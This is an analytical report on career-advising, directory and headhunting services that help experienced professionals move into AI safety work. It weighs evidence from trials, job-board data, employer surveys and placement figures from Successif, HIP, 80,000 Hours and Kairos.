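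There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of one extra new role for every ten people, which would be an excellent result for an hour's conversation. More people in the control group than in the invited group failed to complete the follow-up survey, and those who dropped out may differ from those who stayed. The calls would look more effective than they were if the rejected applicants who found good jobs anyway were the least likely to answer a survey from an organization that had turned them away, and less effective if those who had lost interest dropped out. When the research group Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with different methods, it found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant.

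The trial was also small, with 66 people in one group and 68 in the other. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the invited group found new roles, chance alone would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, about one time in ten. A trial would need around 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a difference. Successif took about three years to advise that many people.

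Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which doesn't depend on survey responses. It called the results promising but acknowledged that its method was subjective and the follow-up short. One commenter, who had discussed the study with the team, thought the write-up should have been more tentative but wanted more of the LinkedIn checks, ideally by a rater who didn't know which group each person had been in. This is good advice for career services generally, because experienced professionals are easy to find on LinkedIn and looking them up costs much less than paying them to complete surveys.

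The trial's calls resemble Successif's advising more than they first appear to, since Successif's advisees average about two sessions. Many of the callers were already familiar with effective altruism, as many of Successif's advisees have been. The organization behind the calls also suspected, from early internal data, that calls do most for people who are keen to help but new to the movement's ideas, and it thought people with professional expertise were another promising group. Experienced outsiders belong to both groups. But the results may carry over less well because the trial wasn't limited to people with established careers, and seeking a job at an animal charity is different from seeking one that a thousand people want. In the absence of better evidence, the trial makes it more likely than not that a call helps some people, though the number is very uncertain.

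The comparison between formats is even less certain. Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that calls had slightly more effect per person, but that the course was slightly better value because it cost much less. In its rough model, a scaled-up course was about twice as cost-effective as calls, but the margins of error were so wide that the organization put little weight on the result. Different people had applied to each service, so differences between the applicants may explain the gap.

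### Job-search training in general

Much more research exists on programs that teach people to look for work. *Effectiveness of job search interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) combined results from 47 programs, each with a control group or something close to it. The odds of getting a job were 2.67 times higher for participants.

Multiplying the odds of finding work by 2.67 raises the chance of finding it by a smaller factor. If 30% of the control group found work, the odds were 30 to 70, and multiplying them by 2.67 gives a success rate of about 53%, which is less than double. If only 5% would have succeeded unaided, the rate rises to about 12%. Fox Business' *Job-Search Training Yields Big Results* overstates the effect by reporting that trainees were 2.67 times more likely to find employment. It also reports that the programs do less for people with special needs, when the study found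 that they do more.

The programs worked better when they taught job-search skills, improved self-presentation, built confidence, encouraged initiative, set goals or enlisted social support. Successif and HIP do most of these things. The programs raised employment only when they addressed both skills and motivation, which suggests that neither mock interviews nor "permission" would be enough on its own.

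In light of the finding on social support, the researchers suggest involving the job seeker's whole family, according to a university's summary of the study, *'Motivation enhancement' key for success in job training programs, study says* (2014). Neither service describes doing this. Successif's advisees report guilt toward their families and worry about moving them, so inviting a spouse to one call would be an easy experiment.

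The effect is probably smaller for experienced people entering AI risk work, for three reasons. Liu and colleagues found that the programs helped middle-aged job seekers less than younger or older ones, and many of Successif's and HIP's participants are middle-aged. The study defined success as obtaining employment, whereas a project manager who already has a good job wants one of a few particular jobs. And better interview technique helps more when there are thousands of suitable openings than when everybody is applying for the same few.

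The average also doesn't show whether a long series of calls works better than a short group program. J-PAL Europe, part of a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programs, reviewed job counseling for people who had been unemployed for a long time or were at risk of it. It noted that programs vary in whether counselors guide or monitor people, how often they meet, and whether they meet individually or in groups. Successif and HIP differ in most of these ways, and in whom they admit. To learn which difference matters, one of them would have to vary a single feature among its own participants. For instance, HIP could give a random half of the participants in one round two calls with an adviser.

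## Job-market research and the roles people are steered toward

The construction manager's adviser had to learn that organizations testing AI systems exist and need people with the manager's experience. Few outsiders would know this, because some employers fill jobs without advertising them and their needs change from year to year. Career services therefore study the job market, as do the training programs that prepare people for it.

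### Successif's database of roles

In October 2023 Successif described its ongoing research on which jobs do most to reduce the risks of AI. Its staff read employers' strategy documents, interview experts and people who work in AI, and follow legal, political and technical developments. These sources can reveal demand before employers advertise jobs. For example, a nonprofit's strategy may call for a testing team it hasn't started hiring, or a new law may require companies to find auditors.

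The staff keep the results in an internal database of role types. For each one, they work out a theory of change, which explains how the work would reduce risk. They also record the tasks, the skills and background required, the organizations where the role could have the most impact, common interview questions, and a way to assess whether a candidate would suit it. An adviser could use an entry to find roles that fit an advisee's skills, or to see what an advisee lacks for a role they already want.

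Successif published only part of the database on its website because it did not want to help "non-impact oriented individuals" get the same jobs. That is a decent reason to withhold the interview questions, since a candidate indifferent to AI risk could use them to rehearse an answer about why they care about it. But Successif's own advisees can rehearse too, which makes the questions a worse test of them as well. Successif could reply that it has already screened its advisees for concern about the risks, though it has asked them only for a partly formed view.

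The reason for secrecy is weaker for the rest of the database. Job adverts already list tasks and skills, and someone who only wants a good salary gains little from the names of small nonprofits that pay less than technology companies. Secrecy also keeps other advisers from using the research and outsiders from checking the roles Successif favored in 2023 against the ones employers later struggled to fill.

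### Evidence from job postings

The most detailed public numbers come from the 80,000 Hours job board. Its staff choose jobs they think could help with the world's most pressing problems, and tag each with the main skills it requires. Between March 2023 and March 2026, they listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security at 540 organizations.

The table shows how common the main tags were across the whole board, at six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek), and among leadership jobs, meaning those with a word like "Chief", "Head" or "Director" in the title. A job can have several tags, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

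| Skill tag | All jobs (3,654) | Six AI companies (645) | Leadership jobs (349) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |

The operations figures are somewhat too high because the tag also covered strategy jobs until mid-2024. Without the strategy jobs, operations would probably make up about 15% of all jobs on the board.

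The last column is somewhat encouraging for experienced managers, since few leadership jobs called for research skills and 52% had a management tag. But 349 leadership jobs in three years is only about ten a month. Lawyers and accountants have fewer options, with 44 jobs tagged legal and 43 tagged finance over the same period. Most of the legal jobs also called for policy skills, so a lawyer would probably do better to look for policy research than for an in-house counsel job.

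The 80,000 Hours job board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (March 2025). Most were for people with one to nine years of experience, and senior jobs were scarcer.

Some of this growth may come from how 80,000 Hours compiles the board. Its staff got better at finding jobs over the period, and they decide what counts as useful work. Policy jobs, for instance, became more common after mid-2023, around when 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy people, or the staff may have looked harder for those jobs.

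A posting also shows only that an employer had an opening, not how many good applicants it had or whether it filled the job. Many jobs never reach a job board. Successif tells advisees that employers never publicly advertise about half of new jobs in the United States. 80,000 Hours thinks senior jobs are especially likely to be missing from job boards, because employers it knows often say they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience.

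### Asking employers what they can't find

Surveys and interviews measure unfilled needs more directly, but they cover far fewer employers. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, by its job board manager Conor Barnes, summarizes answers that 38 leaders of AI safety organizations gave in 2025. The leaders had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand the field. Several said that one to three years building a relevant skill, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough for roles outside technical research.

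Barnes told readers that they don't need ten or more years of experience to contribute, which is encouraging for younger candidates but awkward for services built around experienced people. The summary doesn't give the number of leaders who named each shortage, so readers can't tell how widely each one was reported.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organizations turn away promising juniors and hire people who need little supervision. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions. Most of its interviews were with technical organizations, and only a few were on governance.

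By 2026 the emphasis had moved to people who don't do research. In April, Kairos argued that a lack of generalists had become the field's biggest talent gap. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, an August career guide from 80,000 Hours, draws on two surveys of AI safety employers, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. The employers had the most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior program manager. If the 80,000 Hours survey is the same as the survey of 38 leaders, it is not new evidence.

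This can be reconciled with the job board, where research is by far the most common tag, by comparing the number of new fellows with the number of jobs. In 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*, Kairos and Constellation, which runs a workspace for people in the field, estimate that programs will train about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows in 2026. The board has averaged roughly 520 research jobs and 690 other jobs a year. That makes nearly four new research fellows for every research job, but fewer than one other fellow for every two other jobs.

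This comparison is crude because the board misses many openings, listings have been rising, and plenty of people get operations jobs without a fellowship. Still, the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

Generalist jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, but employers say almost none combine solid experience with a real understanding of AI safety. They tend to get committed people with little experience or experienced people who barely know the field. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy institute IAPS had thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it.

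In a reply collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes gave two reasons why hiring managers and applicants describe the market differently. Applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the particular skills and field knowledge a job requires. An organization can also sincerely believe that more people should work on a problem but not have enough managers to take them on. An adviser who hears that "AI safety needs people" should therefore ask which organization could employ their client in the next six months.

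The organizations describing these shortages also run programs to fix them, or recruit for the jobs they recommend. Kairos at least was arguing partly against its own record, since its largest program trains researchers. More reassuringly, the organizations agree, despite their different interests, that employers in both research and operations are short of people who can run something without close supervision and who already understand why the work matters.

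### Where experienced people are pointed

The most common recommendation for managers is now senior operations. 80,000 Hours describes a chief operating officer as someone who helps set an organization's strategy and then builds the systems to carry it out, including management, hiring and pay. A chief of staff takes on some of an executive's work, sometimes across all their responsibilities and sometimes by running one area. A recruiting lead builds a network, designs work tests and looks for candidates. These jobs matter more as the field expands. 80,000 Hours knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year, and some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years.

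80,000 Hours says hiring managers want knowledge of AI safety for such jobs because the work involves judgment. Someone planning a budget has to decide how much weight to give the possibility that AI will transform the world in three years. Someone choosing media partners has to know what the organization is trying to persuade people of. The requirement is usually lower for jobs with a clear scope, such as building human resources or IT systems. These could be a good way into the field for experienced people, though they may be a step down for a former head of department.

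Some people make the move late in their careers. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* reports that its writer became operations director at MATS in June 2025, about three months after an earlier post on pursuing a late-career shift. One reply came from a 57-year-old who had discovered effective altruism a year before and was spending all day studying, networking and looking for a job. Advisers should probably mention both cases.

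Research management can also, in principle, suit people without a research background. The manager plans projects, sets goals, keeps researchers on track and reviews papers. 80,000 Hours says that managers need some knowledge of the research, though less than the researchers have. Two people advised by Successif, a former school principal and a consultant who joined a technical organization, received offers for this kind of role. They are the strongest examples Successif has given of skills carrying over from earlier careers. Other advisees kept the same occupation and changed only their employer, which is probably easier because a product manager who remains a product manager has only the new field to learn.

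Fieldbuilding jobs, such as running fellowships, courses and events, are attractive because someone who helps ten people into useful jobs is responsible for some share of the work those people do. 80,000 Hours strongly recommends these jobs and specifically asks for people managers, project managers and founders. It is a fieldbuilding organization itself, so it may accept the case for them more readily than others would. But it openly acknowledges that pay is usually lower than in technical work, there is no standard route in, and few employers outside AI safety value the experience.

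80,000 Hours advisers sometimes suggest an "impact sabbatical," in which someone takes a lower salary for a few years and then returns to the private sector. This is less risky for someone with 15 years in banking, who already has the credentials, than for a 25-year-old, who might have trouble explaining three years of organizing fellowships to a bank. The pay isn't always low. In 2026 Kairos advertised senior jobs at $140,000 to $195,000, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

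Former civil servants, political staff and diplomats are best suited to policy work. The people MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, including which agencies exist, how regulation happens and how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learn most of this by working in government, not by reading. But many of the jobs are tied to Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, so a British official who wants to stay in Leeds may find few openings despite having relevant experience.

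The self-guided training that Successif announced in October 2023 also leans toward policy. It planned to release four tracks, one unit at a time, from that November:

- AI media advocacy covers understanding public opinion, giving interviews, handling hostile conversations, and writing op-eds and press releases.
- AI policy advocacy covers working with policymakers and negotiating, including across cultures.
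- AI policy analysis teaches people to diagnose a policy problem, find a feasible solution and defend it.
- AI governance research covers choosing a method, carrying out the research and spreading the findings.

The units are free, and participants can combine them to suit their background. Human graders mark some of the exercises, and participants who pass a final exam get a certificate. The two advocacy tracks are for technical researchers and policy people, and they teach skills rather than facts about AI policy. Successif left teaching those facts to organizations such as BlueDot Impact and the research center GovAI. It also sent people who wanted policy jobs in the United States or the European Union to specialized programs and helped them apply.

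The media track teaches researchers to do some of the communicating themselves rather than training communications professionals, which may be sensible for a small organization that can't afford a press officer. Experienced communicators still have openings, mainly at nonprofits. Between 2023 and 2026, 21% of the nonprofit jobs on the 80,000 Hours board had the outreach tag, compared with 7% of all jobs on the board.

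Demand is clearest in information security, which requires years of practice and where existing professionals can transfer much of their skill directly. But about 46% of the board's information security jobs were at the six AI companies, so advising a security engineer to enter AI risk work will often mean advising them to join one of the firms building the most powerful systems.

Services disagree more about grantmaking, the work of deciding which projects a foundation should fund. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. 80,000 Hours has presented grantmaking as something people move into after gaining expertise in a field, but some funders have hired people soon after graduate school. One argument for this is that sharing the funder's priorities matters more than experience, and that a senior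 person who shares them may be more useful elsewhere. An experienced outsider could therefore lose to someone much younger who has followed the field for years. The outsider's best argument is probably practical knowledge, since someone who has run a lobbying campaign or a laboratory can spot an unrealistic plan that a recent graduate would miss.

There is even less evidence about founders. Several incubators help people start AI safety organizations, but no one has published figures showing that these incubators lack good applicants. According to a podcast summary on the page for 80,000 Hours' *Will AI take power*, funders can't buy a founder who has a convincing account of how the work will reduce risk. Experienced entrepreneurs know how to hire and raise money but may not have that account. Kairos plans an incubator for early 2027 and wants founders who already know the field well, which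 excludes entrepreneurs who are new to it.

### Stepping stones and other routes

Successif advises people who aren't ready for these roles to take a stepping-stone job first, such as an ordinary auditing job before an AI auditing one. In its June 2023 introduction on the EA Forum, it made an exception for people who already have a direct route to something more useful.

The survey of 38 leaders suggests a limit on how long the first job should last. If one to three years is enough to build a skill, a beginner in auditing might reasonably spend two years at an accounting firm. Someone who has been auditing for a decade would gain little there, because they lack knowledge of AI risk and people in the field who can vouch for them. A short contract with an AI safety organization, or even a few hours of volunteering a week, would be a better stepping stone for that person.

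High Impact Professionals (HIP) offers more options. Participants in its program can plan to take a new job, join a nonprofit's board, volunteer, found an organization or donate. The construction manager might keep her salary, leave her children at their school and spend one evening a month on the board of an AI safety charity. She would learn how such an organization works, and its staff would get to know her. This may do less good in the first year than a full-time move, but she is much more likely to do it. HIP favors no cause, so its advice on these options doesn't depend on any view of the AI job market.

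### Jobs at frontier AI companies

The services have to take a more controversial position on jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI. The case for taking such a job is that much of the important safety and security work happens there, with access to models, computing power and colleagues that outsiders lack. The case against, which a commenter put to Kairos, is that people who take these jobs may help the company develop AI faster.

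80,000 Hours has published the fullest account of its view on working at leading AI companies, and that view has changed. In 2023, the summary of its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk. For a time, its job board also listed some non-safety jobs at these companies as a way to gain skills and contacts. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) replaced "many" with "some" and gave its overall recommendation as "it's complicated".

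The 2024 version favors jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risks, such as technical safety research, some governance work, designing rules for the safe release of new systems, and protecting models from theft. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, including sales, marketing, human resources and operations, unless they trust the company enough to feel very good about strengthening it.

Among jobs at safety nonprofits, 80,000 Hours most wants experienced people to take senior operations roles, but it tells them to avoid the same roles at most AI companies. The advice is consistent because good operations make any organization more effective, whatever it does. An operations director who hears only that "AI safety needs operations people" could easily end up with the wrong employer.

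80,000 Hours isn't persuaded by the argument that taking a harmful job makes little difference because someone else would do it anyway. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so the harmful work would get done better too. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent. This reply seems right for senior people, because an excellent head of security or product is much harder to replace than one of a hundred junior engineers.

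In July 2024, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* argued that OpenAI had been reckless and manipulative, and that effective altruist organizations shouldn't go out of their way to give it free help with recruitment. The post allowed that it might still make sense for some people to work there, and that the case against listing Anthropic was less clear. 80,000 Hours had by then limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, and it kept those. Its view was that the board helps people find useful jobs and doesn't endorse the employers.

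The notes 80,000 Hours puts beside its job listings have since become blunter. In early 2026 it recommended almost no jobs at OpenAI apart from safety and security ones. By November its note on Anthropic described the leading companies' race as "gambling with our future". It now advises readers to take a safety job at such a company only if they can make a confident case for the job's impact and have tested that case on other people. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* is less cautious, and in June 2026 it labeled an OpenAI job modeling catastrophic risks "Direct high impact". A Successif adviser told a software developer on the EA Forum that policy jobs at AI companies were among the direct ways to reduce risk.

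### Advice from 2023 and demand in 2026

Successif argued in 2023 that experienced people can manage others, and that argument fits demand in 2026 better than Successif's training did. None of its four training tracks taught operations or management, where employers now report the worst shortages. The policy tracks remain more relevant because leaders surveyed in 2025 still had trouble finding people with policy experience, though a self-guided course can't provide that experience.

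Spending years in another job to prepare for AI risk work looks riskier than it did. 80,000 Hours reports that many organizations, unable to find experienced people who understand their outlook, have turned to training junior staff and promoting them into senior posts. Someone who spends three years preparing elsewhere may find that a younger employee has already been promoted into the job.

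## Talent directories

Many senior jobs never appear on a job board, so suitable people outside the field may not see them, and employers may not know those people exist. Talent directories, such as HIP's and the one Kairos is piloting, let employers search for these people. 80,000 Hours also keeps a candidate database for its headhunting.

### One profile in HIP's directory

According to *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers*, High Impact Professionals' launch announcement from April 2023, a profile includes a CV or LinkedIn page, years of work experience, the amount of money and number of staff the person has managed, the causes that interest them, how long they have been involved with effective altruism, and their availability. The questions about money and staff would suit the construction manager, who has run large budgets and big crews. A 25-year-old with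 three AI safety fellowships would have little to enter there, but would have a much stronger answer to the question about effective altruism.

A candidate decides who may see her profile. High Impact Professionals' *Sign up for our Talent Directory* (2022) describes two separate permissions that the organization (HIP) requested when it began collecting profiles. The first lets HIP share her details with employers and other recruiters, who must use them only for recruiting and not pass them on. The second lets HIP publish her profile on its website, where anyone can read it, including her boss. She can withdraw either permission later.

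Employers can browse the public list or apply for access to a password-protected portal with more candidates and features. By 2025 approved recruiters could filter by type and level of experience, causes, location and familiarity with effective altruism. For example, a recruiter seeking a head of operations for an organization that tests AI systems would find the construction manager by filtering for ten years of experience and an interest in AI. If the recruiter also required familiarity with effective altruism, perhaps as a rough sign that a candidate understands AI risk, the search would exclude her without either of them knowing.

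A recruiter who likes a candidate's profile writes to invite her to apply. She still has to go through the employer's hiring process. Employers can also send HIP a job description, and its staff will suggest people from the cohort program and elsewhere in their network.

High Impact Professionals depends on the candidate or the employer to report a hire. It says it often hears about hires much later, and presumably often not at all.

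The launch also included separate lists of people willing to join a board, volunteer or start a project with someone. If the manager wants to keep her salary, the board list may be more useful to her than the main one.

### Growth and reported hires

HIP's published totals show steady growth in both profiles and employers:

| Date | Profiles | Organizations using the directory |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | about 600 | over 20 |
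| 2024 | over 3,000 | 194 |
| 2025 | over 4,500 | over 290 |

The 2024 figures come from High Impact Professionals' summary of that year, and the 2025 figures from High Impact Professionals' year-end account.

In a 2025 memo, when its directory held over 4,000 profiles, HIP reported 22 confirmed hires, or about one for every 180 profiles. This count is a minimum, given how HIP learns about hires. If people reported only one hire in three, the true number would be 66, or one for every 60 profiles.

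The figure also looks modest from the employers' side. Between 194 and 290 organizations were using the directory at the time, so even if all 22 hires were at different organizations, only about one in ten had a confirmed hire. HIP's totals don't show how many organizations searched regularly and how many got access and forgot about it.

HIP favors no cause, so some of the 22 people probably took jobs unrelated to AI. Some might have found the same job without the directory, and HIP tries to allow for this when it estimates a hire's value.

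For a candidate, though, a one in 180 chance of getting a job is reasonable for the effort of filling in a form. The average applicant for a job with 300 applicants has a one in 300 chance, and applying probably takes longer. A listing is therefore worth roughly one or two ordinary applications, on average. Anyone open to a move should probably have a listing, but shouldn't expect it to replace a job search.

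### Another employer's finalist

Anyone can sign up, so recruiters mostly have to rely on what people write about themselves. Top Candidate nominations add the opinion of an employer that has already tested the person.

*More Sharing of Top Candidates* (Friedrich, 2025) describes how these directories work. HIP gives each employer a private link to send to strong candidates it has turned down, usually finalists. Candidates who want to be listed sign up through the link, so the employer doesn't have to share their data. Some employers have added the link to their standard rejection email for finalists, so sending it takes no further effort. HIP also asks employers to write to finalists from the previous six to twelve months. By autumn 2025 the directory had over 200 Top Candidates, referred by about 40 organizations.

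A nomination is more useful to an employer than a self-written profile, as an invented example shows. Suppose 300 people apply for an operations job, and 15 of them would do it well. After a résumé screen, a work test and interviews, the employer has five finalists, including three of the good 15, and hires one of those three. If a second employer with a similar job wrote to one of the original applicants at random, it would have a one in 20 chance of reaching someone good. If it wrote to one of the four rejected finalists, the chance would be one in two. Reading the applicants' own descriptions wouldn't help nearly as much, because weak candidates also describe themselves as organized and dependable.

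The advantage shrinks when the second job is different from the first. Each employer also decides whom to send the link to, so "Top Candidate" may mean a runner-up at one organization and one of the last fifteen candidates at another. Before 2025, most Top Candidates came from Charity Entrepreneurship, which selects people to found charities, and someone who nearly qualified for that may or may not be a good deputy.

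In September 2025, Friedrich had not yet heard of a hire through the feature. This is not surprising, since most of the nominees had joined only that year, many employers didn't know the feature existed, and reports of hires arrive late. The directory's general rate would also have produced only about one confirmed hire from 200 profiles. In its year-end account, HIP mentions "early evidence" of later hires and fellowships but gives no number.

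Employers in the field already pass the names of finalists to one another by email. One experienced recruiter gets three to five requests a month for names and usually shares those of runners-up who have agreed to it. This works well for employers who know whom to ask, but less well for candidates, who don't know whether anyone is passing on their names. One person who applied for dozens of operations jobs, mostly at AI governance and biosecurity organizations, agreed to let employers share the application whenever a form offered the option, but no other organization ever got in touch.

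### Talent Commons

Training programs have a similar problem with their own applicants. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, described trying to recruit for Frame, a program for communicators, from other programs' applicant pools. Although the applicants had already agreed to let programs share their details, Singh had to find a contact at each organization, ask for its list, wait for a link to its Airtable (an online spreadsheet), search it by hand, and export the right names to an email tool. The people Singh found then had to apply to Frame and answer many of the same questions again.

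Singh had spent a weekend building a prototype to replace all this. In the replies, one reader asked whether HIP's directory would solve the problem, and another wrote that Kairos had been piloting Talent Commons, which was almost exactly what Singh had described. Singh, who runs a fieldbuilding organization, hadn't mentioned either database, so at least one of their intended users may not have known about them.

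Candidates write most of the information in HIP's directory, whereas programs and employers supply the records in Talent Commons. Kairos says that candidates will always be able to see everything on their Talent Commons profile, add to it, or leave the database. Kairos hopes the database will become the usual place to find people to hire or invite to a program, and that it can later be used for shared applications and for tracking participants' outcomes after a program.

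Letting candidates see their records is fair to them, but it may make the records less useful. Reviewers are likely to write kinder comments, or none, if they know the candidate will read them. A record showing only that someone reached the last round at a particular program would avoid this problem and still be useful.

Talent Commons is in use as a pilot. A 2026 listing on Effective Altruism's opportunities board sought a contract engineer to build it in three to five months. By September the pilot was running. Kairos described the participants as important fieldbuilding organizations in the United States and said it expected many more soon, but didn't name them. Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations*, a job advert from mid-2026, mentions MATS, GovAI and the policy fellowship Horizon as the kind of program the database is for, but that doesn't show that all three have joined. Kairos has not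 published the number of profiles, searches or hires.

According to the same advert, the new manager will sign up partner organizations and get them "actually using the platform". Effective Altruism's board still carried a similar Kairos listing, with a deadline of September 25. Getting partners to use the platform is probably the hardest part of the project. Each program benefits from searching other programs' lists but has to do some work to share its own, so a busy program will be tempted to search without contributing.

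For now, experienced people will probably get less out of Talent Commons than newcomers will. Kairos focuses its own matching work on early-career people because it thinks 80,000 Hours already handles senior headhunting well. The construction manager would get into the database only by applying to a participating program or employer, and many training programs suit people much younger than her. The workshops Kairos plans for mid-career people could change this.

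### Why there is no common application

People in the effective altruism movement have been proposing a shared application form since at least 2022. It could save applicants time. In the last quarter of 2025, at least five organizations working on or near AI were hiring for similar operations jobs and asking nearly the same questions, with different word limits. If 300 people apply for each job and spend half an hour on each form, applicants spend a total of 750 hours on the five forms.

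In 2025, a recruiter whose company had run several dozen hiring rounds explored a shared application system with a funder. People would apply once and choose which organizations could see their application. Some would also do an interview or work test, so that employers could skip the first stages of their own hiring.

The recruiter surveyed several dozen organizations. They wanted such a system to exist, and about 20 said they would use it, at least for operations jobs. But they intended to keep advertising and running their own application process, partly to get a more varied set of candidates and partly because they thought their hiring was different from everyone else's.

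Using the organizations' own estimates, the recruiter calculated that a shared application with vetting would save them 500 to 1,350 hours a year in total. Without vetting, it might save half that. Running the system well would have taken more hours than it saved, because an easier application attracts more applicants, and staff who weren't hiring for a particular job would spend much of their time assessing people no employer wanted.

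This calculation leaves out the applicants' time. If the same 300 people applied for all five operations jobs, a single form would save them 600 hours in one quarter, more than the low estimate of employers' savings in a year. In practice the overlap is smaller, and an easier form would draw in people who wouldn't otherwise have applied. Even so, the system might be worth running for the field as a whole, and a funder who cares about keeping good candidates might reasonably pay for it. But employers decide whether to use it, and the recruiter noted that employers mostly think about their own time.

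Trust was the other obstacle. Many organizations worried that if one group did the vetting, its mistakes would affect everybody. Those willing to trust the recruiter's company had mostly worked with it before and been happy with the result. The recruiter thought the company had perhaps half the credibility it needed, and that a newcomer would have very little.

One suggestion in the discussion that followed was to start by offering employers partly vetted candidates alongside their own applicants, then gradually become a common application. HIP's directory already resembles the first step. It avoids much of the trust problem because HIP doesn't judge the candidates. A recruiter who sees that someone was a finalist at an organization they respect can decide how much weight to give that.

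### Old profiles and private ones

A directory goes out of date unless someone maintains it. People change jobs, move to another country or lose interest, and few remember to update a form they filled in two years ago. In 2022, people listed in HIP's directory had to contact HIP to change their details. If few people have left the directory, about two-thirds of the 4,500 profiles at the end of 2025 were more than a year old. A recruiter who writes to ten people and hears back from two may not search the directory again.

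HIP already sends its program participants a reminder every six months. It could do the same for everyone in the directory and hide those who don't reply. The number of people listed would fall, perhaps a lot, which would be awkward because HIP reports that number as a sign of progress, but recruiters would waste less time.

Reminders won't stop the best people from leaving first. Suppose 100 people join on the same day, 20 of them strong candidates. Each month, 15% of the strong candidates and 3% of the others find a job and take down their profiles. After a year, about three strong candidates and 56 others remain, so the strong share has dropped from 20% to about 5%. If they leave their profiles up instead, the list looks as good as it did at the start, but most of its strong candidates are no longer available. New sign-ups help, and so does searching for recent ones first. Top Candidates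 probably goes stale faster than most directories, because someone who came second for one job is likely to get another soon.

Experienced people usually have a job to lose, so privacy matters more to them than to students. HIP tells its partners not to pass profiles on, but it can't easily enforce this, and someone who withdraws consent can't be sure that a recruiter hasn't kept a copy. Talent Commons will hold more sensitive information, including who applied where and perhaps how far they got. The field is small, and the person searching may well know the candidate's manager. Kairos seems to expect this problem, because the engineer's job included work on controlling who can see what. For now, the construction manager would be wise to let HIP show her profile to recruiters but keep it off the public website until she has told her boss.

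## Headhunting and employer matching

In a headhunting search, the employer describes the person it needs and someone else goes through the candidates, whereas an employer using a directory does its own searching. Headhunting helps people whose strengths don't fit a search filter. For example, a headhunter who hears that an organization is about to move offices and double its staff might think of the construction manager. But the employer has to trust the headhunter's judgment, because it never sees the people the headhunter left out.

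80,000 Hours has published the most detail about its headhunting searches. It began them in 2018 and stopped in January 2021, when early data suggested they were less cost-effective than advising. It restarted them in 2023 because it knew more people's careers, the field had more jobs, and it had come to think that very powerful AI might arrive soon (80,000 Hours, 2025). That possibility favors headhunting because a search can put someone in a job within months.

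### A search at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advert from August 2026, describes the steps in a search. A headhunter first talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads the manager's feedback on an earlier list. The headhunter then uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft a rubric for scoring candidates, and adjusts it. The system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and the headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300, removes those who don't fit and adds anyone else who comes to mind. The hiring manager gets the final list and writes to promising candidates, inviting them to apply or suggest someone else. A search takes the headhunter two to five hours.

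Suppose an organization that tests AI systems wants a head of operations. The rubric might give points for managing large budgets, leading a team through rapid growth, and knowing something about AI safety. The construction manager would score well on the first two. Her score on the third would depend on whether the database includes her short course.

A candidate who makes the list gets an email from an organization she may never have heard of. A traditional headhunter would probably phone her and try to persuade her to take the job, but 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it doesn't pitch jobs to candidates or help employers assess them. This saves time and works well enough for people who are already looking, but someone content in construction may just delete the email.

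In April 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a much quicker kind of search in which the hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced the list, and a person checked it, which could take as little as five minutes. It completed 100 searches that quarter, up from a previous record of 47, but wasn't sure how the results compared with those of human searches. According to its *Half-year update*, by the end of the year it had shifted development from fully automated searches to human searches assisted by AI. It thought a few excellent searches for top organizations were worth more than many good ones. It hasn't published a comparison of the two methods, but its return to spending several hours per search suggests that the quick lists weren't good enough for the most important jobs.

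### Searches, placements and people missing from the database

In the second quarter of 2026, 80,000 Hours ran 187 searches for 79 organizations. Hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, about 11 times per search. The August 2026 hiring announcement that De Santis coordinated for 80,000 Hours also reports that the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

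Dividing the 40 placements by the 187 searches doesn't give a success rate, because the searches cover three months and the placements more than a year and a half. Many of the 187 probably hadn't led to a hire by August, and most of the 40 people must have come from earlier searches. The announcement also counts placements in "impactful opportunities", which may include fellowships or contracts as well as permanent jobs.

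From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that it thinks a search affected, or about one for every 20 searches. The true rate is probably higher, because more than half of the searches took place in 2025 and some of those employers were still hiring. In the 15 placements that came in 2025, the employer hired someone it wasn't already considering and who hadn't applied another way.

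In *Talent Database Lead*, another advert from August 2026, 80,000 Hours estimates a one in six chance that the person an employer eventually hires is on the list it sent the employer. About half of the people hired were never in its database, and the share is closer to two-thirds for the searches it considers most important.

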